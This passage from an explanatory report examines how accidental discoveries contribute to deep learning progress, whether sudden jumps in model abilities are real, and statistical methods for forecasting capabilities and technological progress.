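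*Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) compared papers from before and after the move, using universities that hadn't yet switched as controls. The study covered about 2.4 million publications by more than 520,000 scientists at 115 universities. After the move, scientists who were more open to new ideas began citing newer and less familiar work, and published more innovative papers than less open colleagues. Those with deep experience in a field relied more on older and familiar references, but depth of experience made no significant difference to how innovative the papers were. Nahm and colleagues think experienced scientists fell back on papers they already had because the move made journals harder to find.

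The experiment suggests that the number of accidental discoveries depends on who is around to notice them as well as on the tools they have, although citing an unfamiliar journal is very different from discovering penicillin.

In deep learning, the obvious candidate for the new instrument is the larger model, together with the computing power needed to train it. Several cases fit well, including GPT-3's ability to write Python, the independent discovery of step-by-step prompting by several people, and Piper's authorship test, which earlier models had failed.

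*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that read text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A researcher with a small budget would therefore have badly underestimated the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. Researchers without a great deal of computing power would try such a method once and abandon it.

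The growth in model size seems to explain the late-noticed abilities quite well. It seems a rather poor explanation for the findings about how networks learn, because grokking, double descent and adversarial examples did not require large models.

The comparison with microscopes is also imperfect because cells existed before anyone could see them, whereas an ability doesn't exist until somebody trains a model that has it. Another model of similar size may lack it, as the chess ratings of OpenAI's models showed, so "anyone with the same instrument" can mean anyone with access to one company's model. *Serendipity Revisited* asks whether dependence on tools lets whoever controls the machines decide what gets discovered. This concern applies more strongly to AI models than to microscopes.

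If the instrument explanation is even partly right, a forecaster can expect surprises to cluster around the release of more powerful models, but can't know what those surprises will be. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) sets out a table of scientific methods and proposes using the gaps in it to predict where breakthroughs could come from. That would be a much stronger kind of forecast, but a list of past successes is weak evidence that it would work.

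### Why the counts are unreliable

Scientific papers tend to leave out accidents. When Thomas published his rabbit experiments in 1956, he wrote only that he had injected the animals "for reasons not relevant to the present discussion". Two sociologists learned about the accident from a newspaper. The grokking paper also doesn't mention its forgotten run.

Crediting a discovery to luck used to sound like an insult. The historian of science William Whewell wrote in 1847 that no scientific discovery could justly be considered due to accident. McCay-Peet and Wells cite a review suggesting that biomedical researchers now report accidental discoveries quite often. If a count of such discoveries rose over the decades, the rise might therefore reflect researchers' greater willingness to report them.

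Accidents that lead nowhere are also missing from the record. Ross and colleagues call this a publication bias, since people tell these stories only when they end well. Engineers have presumably forgotten to stop many training runs, most of which probably added cost without leading to a discovery. Without knowing how many accidents led nowhere, nobody can say how often accidents lead to progress, and a company can't work out whether to encourage them.

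People also define serendipity loosely. Yaqub lists Salvarsan, an early drug, among the discoveries that people have called serendipitous, but it was the 606th preparation its discoverer tried, which sounds much more like a long search than a lucky break. Ross and colleagues warn of "conceptual bloat", because almost any discovery can be traced to some moment of surprise.

Some stories of accidental discovery aren't true. Robert Merton, whose archive Yaqub used, acknowledged that many of his anecdotes were exaggerated or apocryphal. He wrote reminders in the margins to check them but mostly never did. Yaqub required only that his examples be plausible, because he was building a classification. Estimating how often discoveries are accidental from such a collection would require a higher standard. Deep learning has doubtful stories too, such as the claim that a model taught itself Bengali.

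Any count of accidental discoveries will miss some that were never reported as accidents, and will be inflated by loose definitions and embellished stories. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Fifteen cases under five definitions

The cases already described show how much the definition of "accidental" can change the result. The catalogue of unplanned abilities and behaviours contains ten. Grokking, in-context learning and step-by-step reasoning bring the total to 13, and two planned advances, the transformer and learning from human feedback, bring it to 15. This total counts GPT-3's coding once, for Python.

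| What counts as accidental | Cases this adds | Running total | Share of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody was looking for it, and there is evidence from the time | Sentiment neuron, emergent misalignment, agents' message board | 3 | 20% |
| The same, but later recollections are enough | Adversarial examples, GPT-3's Python, grokking | 6 | 40% |
| Doubtful cases too | Double descent, subliminal learning | 8 | 53% |
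| Late-noticed abilities and behaviours too | Step-by-step reasoning, Sydney, chess, identifying an author | 12 | 80% |
| Overshoots too | In-context learning | 13 | 87% |

*Scientific Creativity* defines a major serendipitous discovery more strictly, as a highly useful combination of ideas that nobody could have produced deliberately and whose usefulness nobody could have anticipated from prior knowledge. Read literally, this definition excludes adversarial examples, because Biggio's group produced them on purpose.

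*Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* sorts discoveries into four patterns: pure chance, chance findings that lead to planned ones, planned work that leads to chance findings, and entirely planned discoveries. Most of the deep learning cases fit the two middle patterns, so a count restricted to pure chance would miss them. For example, GPT-3's ability to write Python was a chance finding that led OpenAI to build Codex deliberately, while emergent misalignment was a chance finding from a planned study of something else.

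Counting derivatives, as the drug study did, raises the share of progress that is accidental. Codex would count because of GPT-3's unplanned ability to write Python, and reasoning models would count because of what the AI Dungeon players discovered. One could even include the GPT models, since the sentiment neuron encouraged OpenAI to train larger predictors, but the word "accidental" would then be too broad to be useful.

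None of the five shares is an estimate for the whole field, because most of the 15 cases were included for having surprised someone. A fairer test is to start with the progress itself and trace where it came from.

### Weighing discoveries by what they contributed

Using data from hundreds of published models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Efficiency therefore doubled roughly every eight months.

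Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They first removed or replaced one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes increased the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the components together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement over an LSTM, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate results.

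That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained networks of different sizes to see whether any of the gains grew with scale. Two did, the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers and the gain from correcting how developers divided computing power between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra computing power into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which became known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained this way. Later work traced the earlier error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 study.

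These results account for a gain of about 3,360-fold when extended to the training budgets of 2023. Because the gains multiply, they are easiest to compare in doublings. A 352-fold gain is about 8.5 doublings, and the whole 3,360-fold gain is about 11.7.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Doublings | Share of the total | Was anyone looking for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% | Yes, a network that was faster to train |
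| Correcting the balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% | Yes, the best use of a training budget |
| Smaller changes together | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% | Apparently, as improvements to training |

The last column is a judgement based on the history of each advance, since Gundlach and colleagues don't examine whether anyone was looking for these gains. The transformer was a planned invention, but some of its value came as a surprise because its inventors could hardly have measured how large its advantage would become at compute budgets that didn't yet exist.

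Ho and colleagues' total is about 6.5 times larger than the part explained here. The rest may come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small inventions that nobody tested. Even if all of this unexplained part and all of the smaller changes were accidental, they would make up only about 28 per cent of the 22,000-fold gain, counted in doublings.

That ceiling is rough. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million weights, and a modest error in the LSTM's measured trend would change the result substantially. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with only a 60-fold gain, about 41 per cent of their total, which leaves more room for accidents. But a critic, Whitfill, has argued that the 22,000 may be about ten times too high, in which case no gap remains to explain. The role of data is especially uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues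 ran no experiments on it and cite a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

Measured progress also depends on the starting point. A series of increasingly large modern transformers appears to gain about 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with slightly older transformers, because its advantage over them stays at about twofold. If the table started with the transformers of 2017, a gain of about tenfold would remain, and correcting the 2020 recipe would account for more than half of the doublings.

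A more basic problem for forecasters is that one invention, the transformer, supplies 72 per cent of the total. If it had been an accident, the accidental share by weight would have risen from a small fraction to at least 72 per cent. A history dominated by one event is very weak evidence about whether the next event of that size will be planned.

Training efficiency also leaves out the gains from reasoning models, where unplanned finds have probably contributed most. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to these models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the models cost much more to run. That is another 3.3 doublings, which would make up about 22 per cent of the new total if added to the 11.7 in the table. This is the only large gain here with an unplanned find near its start, when people first noticed step-by-step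 reasoning. But that find deserves far less than full credit for the gain, because developers spent years deliberately building on the idea.

Most of the other accidental discoveries score zero on this scale, because knowing about adversarial examples or emergent misalignment doesn't make a model cheaper to train. They matter because they changed what people knew about the systems they had built, and there is no agreed way to measure that change.

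## Are sudden jumps in ability real, and can they be foreseen?

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that large language models are unusual in combining predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. They argued that the predictable loss encourages companies to build such models quickly, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate what will happen after release.

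Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA improved sharply only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

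An ability that shows no improvement as models grow can still appear at a larger scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed building a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, later clearly beat chance without that redesign.

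The model sizes in these examples are out of date. Wei and colleagues warned that better data could make an ability appear in a smaller model, and it soon did. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* notes that a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU because it had more training text and better filtering. People still disagree about whether the jumps are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly, but notes that researchers dispute the suddenness.

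### A steady gain that looks like a leap

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the leaps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p* then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰, if its errors are independent.

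| Tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens halves with each row. A plot of wrong tokens therefore shows steady progress, while a plot of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises suddenly. Small tests exaggerate the jump, because a model that answers 0.6 per cent of questions correctly has a better than even chance of getting none right on a test of 100 questions.

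Errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the published curves well. They checked it on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also made image networks' abilities appear to jump by choosing a harsh enough measure.

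They then looked at the jumps others had reported on BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92 per cent of these jumps appeared under two scoring rules, one that demands an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's top choice is right. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because the figure would be high anyway if most of the tests used those two rules.

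Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, as small models got larger, the probability they assigned to the right answer rose steadily while their scores stayed near chance. They added that this didn't let them predict the size at which scores would rise.

### What the objection leaves standing

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the Stanford work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. One reply to that work is that people usually care whether the whole answer is right. A program with one wrong character may not run, even if the rest are right. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about policy, where the measure that matters may be all or nothing.

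That reply doesn't make the jump unpredictable. A forecaster who knew that token accuracy had risen from 60 to 80 per cent could have extended the trend and raised the result to the tenth power. This works only if the forecaster already has the right answers and each can be written in only one way.

Some jumps in ability still appear when researchers change how they measure it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, researchers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 models on the same text and scored them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU and GSM8K, models of every size did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. The probability that models assigned to the correct choice on MMLU also stayed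 flat until that point. Snell and colleagues found a similar bend on MMLU and a test of common sense when they used a smooth measure.

Forecasters predict loss best, so a threshold in loss would be useful to them, but it holds only for models with the same training text, tokens and architecture. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a case in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities on data unlike their training text.

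Some tasks also require a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve with too few layers, however its answers are scored. Induction heads similarly need two layers.

### Runs that differ only by luck

Most charts of ability against model size use one model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at many sizes. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

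At many network sizes, some runs handled the longer sums and others failed, with few in between. This split remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, so strict marking hadn't caused it. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The first successful runs appeared at sizes well below the one where most runs succeeded.

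In a made-up example, training runs at four increasing sizes succeed 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time, and a company trains one model at each size. About 71 per cent of the time, its chart will show a single clean jump from failure to success. The jump will fall between the second and third sizes in about 34 per cent of cases, between the third and fourth in 23 per cent, and between the first and second in 15 per cent. The jump is real for the models on the chart, but where it appears depends largely on chance.

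Training a large language model hundreds of times was too expensive for Zhao and colleagues, so they took a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, reset its last layers to random values, and retrained it 80 times on news mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some runs scored close to zero because they never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. The others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. With three times as many weights, every run learned the format. Much of this jump therefore comes from learning to answer A, B, C or D, which is a simpler skill than answering the questions correctly.

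Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that luck played a similar role in complete training runs. They studied ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. One task was to continue a repeated series of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights, and larger models learned it earlier on average. When a model learned the skill, it did so abruptly, between one saved copy and the next. When they copied a few attention patterns from the later copy into the earlier one, it gained most of the skill.

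So the objection explains the arithmetic leaps well, but not the late start on MMLU or the split between runs. If strict scoring hides steady progress, forecasters can see that progress in advance by using a finer measure, but if success depends on the random seed, they can at best estimate its probability.

### Measuring success that looks like zero

The most direct way to find hidden progress is to let a weak model try many times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PassUntil. The model attempts a problem until it has passed once or twice or made about 100,000 attempts. Dividing passes by attempts gives a success rate that an ordinary test would record as zero.

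If loss follows a scaling law, the success rate *P* should follow

*P* = exp(−*c* / *N*^*a*)

where *N* is the number of weights and *c* and *a* are constants to fit. Suppose a model with 100 million weights passes once in 10,000 attempts and one with 200 million passes once in 1,000. Then −ln *P* has dropped from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If each doubling takes off another quarter, a model with 1.6 billion weights should pass about 5 per cent of the time. An ordinary test would probably have recorded zero for both of the small models.

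Hu and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion weights, then predicted the scores of a 2.4-billion-weight model that took roughly two and a half times as much computing power to train as the largest of the others. They predicted that it would score 5.987 per cent on the Python problems OpenAI wrote to test Codex, and it scored 5.990. That error of 0.05 per cent, the result people quote, was the smallest of four. For a second series of models, the predictions were off by about 3 per cent on the same problems and by 1.7 per cent on questions about dates. The prediction for guessing films from emoji was 19 per cent too high.

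The method doesn't yet work for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses obscure the signal. It also failed on an important kind of task, picking up deliberately odd patterns from a prompt. On five of eight such tests, success grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues could fit a curve to these results afterwards but couldn't predict them. They suspect that larger models switch to a better internal method, much as a network does in grokking. If so, results from before the switch are of little use for predicting performance after it.

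### Bringing the jump forward

Snell and colleagues took a different route, using finetuning, a short spell of extra training on examples of one task. A finetuned model begins to beat chance at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. More finetuning examples bring that point forward further. Snell's group finetuned weak models on different amounts of data, recorded where each set began to improve, and fitted the curve

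*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^*a* + *C*

Here *D* is the number of finetuning examples, *E* is the loss at which scores start to rise, and the other letters are constants. Extending the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt gives a forecast for ordinary use.

The forecasts were based on 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models, nearly all of which scored at chance, and were checked against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. For MMLU and GSM8K, the forecast could be made from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear, but a test of common sense and one of grammar required models trained with about half.

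Snell and colleagues also applied the method to LLaMA 2 on a set of hard programming problems, where the largest version, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16 per cent. They predicted that improvement would begin when the loss had fallen by another 0.15, which they estimated would take about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error within the 0.1 tolerance could mean misjudging the size by a factor of two or three. They had no larger LLaMA 2 to check the prediction against.

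It's also unclear why the method works. Finetuning might speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or it might elicit an ability the model already had. In the second case, a successful forecast would partly be detecting an existing ability.

OpenAI has forecast a model's results using smaller models with about a thousandth of its computing power, but those forecasts were for abilities that the smaller models already showed. When smaller models still perform at chance, the best forecast so far has reached only about a fourfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would provide the equivalent of a fourfold increase in about 16 months.

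### Watching a model read the answer

A model that can't solve a problem may still rank the correct next step highly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran models on solutions written by an expert, which could be a person or a stronger model. At each token they recorded measures such as how highly the model ranked the expert's token and how uncertain its prediction was. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, for instance by giving rare words more weight.

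They tested the method on one open model, OLMo-3-7B, using saved copies from the first 80,000 steps of training to forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on computing power. The new method was off by 0.1 points on MMLU but by 6.9 on a set of science questions, and it had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks.

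All of these forecasts concern later stages of the same training run, not a larger model. Patel and colleagues also used the measures to rank 18 different models on six much harder reasoning tests. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss. This ranking is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't predict when any of them will reach a given score.

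### Drawing the upper edge

The three methods so far use a planned series of models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the scores of about 7,000 models released by many different teams. For each of six benchmarks, it plots score against the computing power used in pretraining and fits an S-shaped curve with 98 per cent of models below it. Each curve estimates the score a good developer can reach with a given amount of computing power. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the estimates are 54 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions.

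To check whether the curves last, they fitted each curve to models from one period and compared it with models from the next, a few months later. On four benchmarks, between 96 and 100 per cent of the newer models fell below the old curve, close to the intended 98. The mathematics curve kept rising, so the old one was too low.

This is less impressive than it looks, because a flat line that ignored computing power did nearly as well. It missed the intended share by an average of 3.6 percentage points across the six benchmarks, against 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The checks also covered only budgets that earlier models had used. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new training method could lift the whole edge at the same budget. Their approach would show such a change once enough models had used the method, so it is better for detecting accidental discoveries than for forecasting them.

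### Forecasting a single run

None of these methods predicts when a particular training run will acquire an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when induction heads would form, using the earlier head that labels each word with the one before it as a warning sign.

The first experiment used 30 two-layer transformers trained on the same artificial language with the same settings but different random seeds. They acquired the copying ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps earlier, which is about 15 per cent of the training up to that point, and the order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the runs acquired the ability. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was in effect detecting the change as it happened.

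Howe tried unusually hard to prove the work wrong. Howe put each rule and prediction in a public repository before running the experiment, though no outside body held the record. Howe then applied the fixed rule to new runs, predicting a 300-step window for each. All ten forecasts were right for a wider network with less repetition in its training text, and nine out of ten were right for a different artificial language.

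Howe also trained networks that could never acquire the ability, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm never went off in these networks, so Howe designed a language in which labelling each word with the previous one was useful for another reason. There, it went off in all ten networks that couldn't learn to copy. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in behaviour at the same time.

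In another test, the gap did not stay fixed at 975 steps. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, more than doubled it. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the ability usually appeared at about 1.19 times the step number of the alarm. Five advance forecasts were then made with this new rule, and all five were correct.

Across the three rounds of advance tests, 24 of 25 forecasts were correct, which is good evidence that an abrupt jump can be foreseen. But the tests covered only one ability, in networks small enough to train on a single graphics card, and researchers already knew which component comes first. Howe says that most worrying abilities have no known precursor. A company that trains one huge model also has no deliberately blocked copies on which to measure false alarms.

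### When small models mislead

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small or medium-sized models, and results at that scale often fail to hold for larger ones. One such failure is Cobbe and colleagues' estimate that GSM8K would need a model with 10¹⁶ weights. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably.

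Experiments by Lourie and colleagues suggest that much of the trouble comes from poor tuning. Before training, engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, and small models are very sensitive to them. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and checked them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law, and 16 weren't enough to fit one reliably. A rough law appeared with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million weights to 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

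This means that some failed forecasts were avoidable. It also suggests another source of false jumps. If a team tunes all its models equally lightly, the small ones will do worse than they should, which makes the improvement in the large ones look bigger than it is. Lourie and colleagues found that extrapolation magnifies small errors even with careful tuning, and they recommend using small models more to learn how a design behaves than to predict exact numbers. Their experiments also kept the training data fixed, which companies rarely do from one model to the next.

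### Someone has to write the test first

All of these forecasts start with an ability someone has already named. PassUntil needs a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. Finetuning needs examples of the task, and Patel's measures need expert solutions to it. Zhang's curves need benchmark scores from thousands of models. Howe needed a test for copying and knowledge of the component that makes copying possible.

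Of the surprises described earlier, Claude's identification of Kelsey Piper was probably the easiest to foresee with these methods, because she already had a test for it. Someone could have asked earlier models for a thousand guesses at the author of each passage, counted how often they named her, and checked whether that rate was rising faster than it did for passages by other people.

The same approach would have failed to predict the effect of step-by-step reasoning. Extrapolating GPT-3's published multiplication score to larger models would have forecast only how well they multiply without writing out the steps. No test existed for GPT-3's ability to build websites, so there was no score to extrapolate.

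In 2022 Wei and colleagues suggested looking for the next emergent abilities among the dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models then did no better than chance. But they wrote that we probably don't know the full range of tasks a language model can do from a prompt.

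## How can unplanned finds add up to a steady trend?

An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down next year, but it can predict its total claims quite well if it covers many houses and they aren't all on the same street. Progress that depends on unplanned finds can be predictable in the same way. The formula used earlier for progress, (*h* + *r* × *g*) × *T*, includes only the average rate and size of finds. How much actual progress differs from that average depends mostly on how many finds contribute to it.

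### Many small finds or one large one

Suppose finds arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of *λ* a year. Each adds a random gain *X* to progress on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold improvement always counts as one unit. Over *T* years, the total gain has

mean = *λT* × E[*X*]

variance = *λT* × E[*X*²]

where E stands for an average. The square root of the variance gives the typical distance from the mean, and dividing that by the mean gives the relative spread. The mean grows in proportion to *T* but the typical distance only in proportion to its square root, so the relative spread shrinks over longer periods.

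Two hypothetical fields each gain 0.5 units a year on average, about a threefold improvement. One makes ten small finds a year and the other makes one large find. In both, the gain from each find follows an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and large ones increasingly rare, so E[*X*²] is twice the square of the average gain per find and the relative spread is √(2/*λT*).

| | Ten small finds a year | One large find a year |
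|---|---|---|
| Average gain per find | 0.05 units (12%) | 0.5 units (about threefold) |
| Relative spread over one year | 45% | 141% |
| Relative spread over five years | 20% | 63% |
| Chance of a year with no finds | 1 in 22,000 | 37% |

Over five years, both fields should improve about 300-fold. The range within one standard deviation of that is 100-fold to 1,000-fold in the first field and 8-fold to 12,000-fold in the second.

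These formulas apply whether or not anyone was looking for the finds. Planning helps a forecaster only if it makes their timing and size easier to know in advance. If five of the ten small finds arrived exactly on schedule, with known gains, the one-year spread would fall from 45 to 32 per cent. Replacing the one large find with ten small ones cuts the spread much more, from 141 to 45 per cent. How concentrated the gains are therefore matters more than whether each find was planned, and a field that relies on one big planned invention can be harder to forecast than one that relies on dozens of small accidents.

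### Smooth loss from abrupt learning

A similar argument may explain why a network's loss falls smoothly even though some of its abilities appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that the *k*-th most common quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*^(*α*+1), where *α* is a positive constant.

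Say that learning a quantum lowers the loss on the tokens that need it from *b* to *a*. Once a network has learned the first *n* quanta, its average loss is *a*, plus (*b* − *a*) times the share of tokens that need a quantum it hasn't learned. Adding up those remaining shares gives approximately

*L* = *a* + *C*/*n*^*α*

where *C* is a constant. If a network with twice as many weights can hold twice as many quanta, this is a scaling law of the kind that researchers fit to real models.

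The researchers tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether three particular digits in a 100-digit string of zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. The most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped sharply, generally earlier for the more common subtasks, yet the total loss followed a smooth power law.

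Michaud and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens need several quanta, but gradual learning would produce the same pattern. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

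Later work gives some support to the idea of hidden jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for groups of training examples whose loss changed at the same time. In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, these groups matched the positions of the digits. When they also separated the changes by the direction in which the weights were moving, they could see the network learning to carry. They also found hidden breakthroughs in a model trained on English text.

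According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) nevertheless uses the theory to explain how an architecture's ability to do certain artificial tasks that others can't might show up in ordinary training as a smooth gain in efficiency.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. With the *α* of 0.083 they measured on Pythia, a skill useful half as often as another would need a model with about 1.9 times as many weights.

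But a skill can be rare in text and still matter a lot. Suppose a model needs a skill for one token in a million, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then falls by 0.000005. OpenAI's loss was falling by about 0.022 a year even before the decline sped up in 2026, which is more than 4,000 times as much, so nobody could tell from the loss that a model had learned such a skill.

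### Fifty-three technologies

Researchers' finds have a longer record than networks' skills, because people have tracked the costs of many technologies for decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*(*t*) is a random shock. A lucky year has a lasting effect, because next year's progress starts from wherever this year's ended. The same is true in the random-arrival model, since a field normally keeps what it has found.

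A forecaster takes the average of the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead. The expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* inside the brackets comes from future shocks adding up. The *τ*²/*m* comes from misjudging the slope, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. The factor in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate the size of the shocks. With a record of five yearly changes, the typical error is 4.5 times the size of a yearly shock at five years ahead and 14 times at 20 years. With 16 yearly changes, it is 2.8 times at five years and 7.2 times at 20 years.

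To test this, Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and milk, from various past dates using only earlier data. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, probably because good and bad years tended to come in runs. When the researchers adjusted for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well, though they had chosen the size of the adjustment to produce that match.

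Longer records gave better forecasts. For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted. Several trends had clearly broken, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting at the time would have had a harder job, because they couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

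The data also roughly show how concentrated the gains were. For transistors, yearly shocks were about half as large as the average yearly improvement, as the random-arrival model predicts for roughly nine finds a year. For DNA sequencing, the shocks were about as large as the improvement, which in the model corresponds to only two finds a year. Costs also change for other reasons, so the true number of finds was probably higher in both cases.

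A trend can be real and still leave a very wide range of outcomes. If Ho and colleagues are right that the efficiency of AI training doubles every eight months, it has recently improved slightly faster than DNA sequencing became cheaper. If its yearly shocks are also as large as those in DNA sequencing, a five-year forecast based on 11 years of data would predict a gain of about 180-fold, with a range of 15-fold to 2,200-fold for one typical error either side. This is only an illustration, since AI progress may be steadier than progress in DNA sequencing.

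### If one team misses it

Technologies also advance more steadily when many teams are searching. If one team has a 10 per cent yearly rate of making a particular find, the expected wait is ten years. With twenty independent teams at the same rate, the expected wait falls to six months, and the chance that at least one team succeeds within a year rises from about 10 to 86 per cent. Luck may then determine which team makes the find first but have little effect on when it happens.

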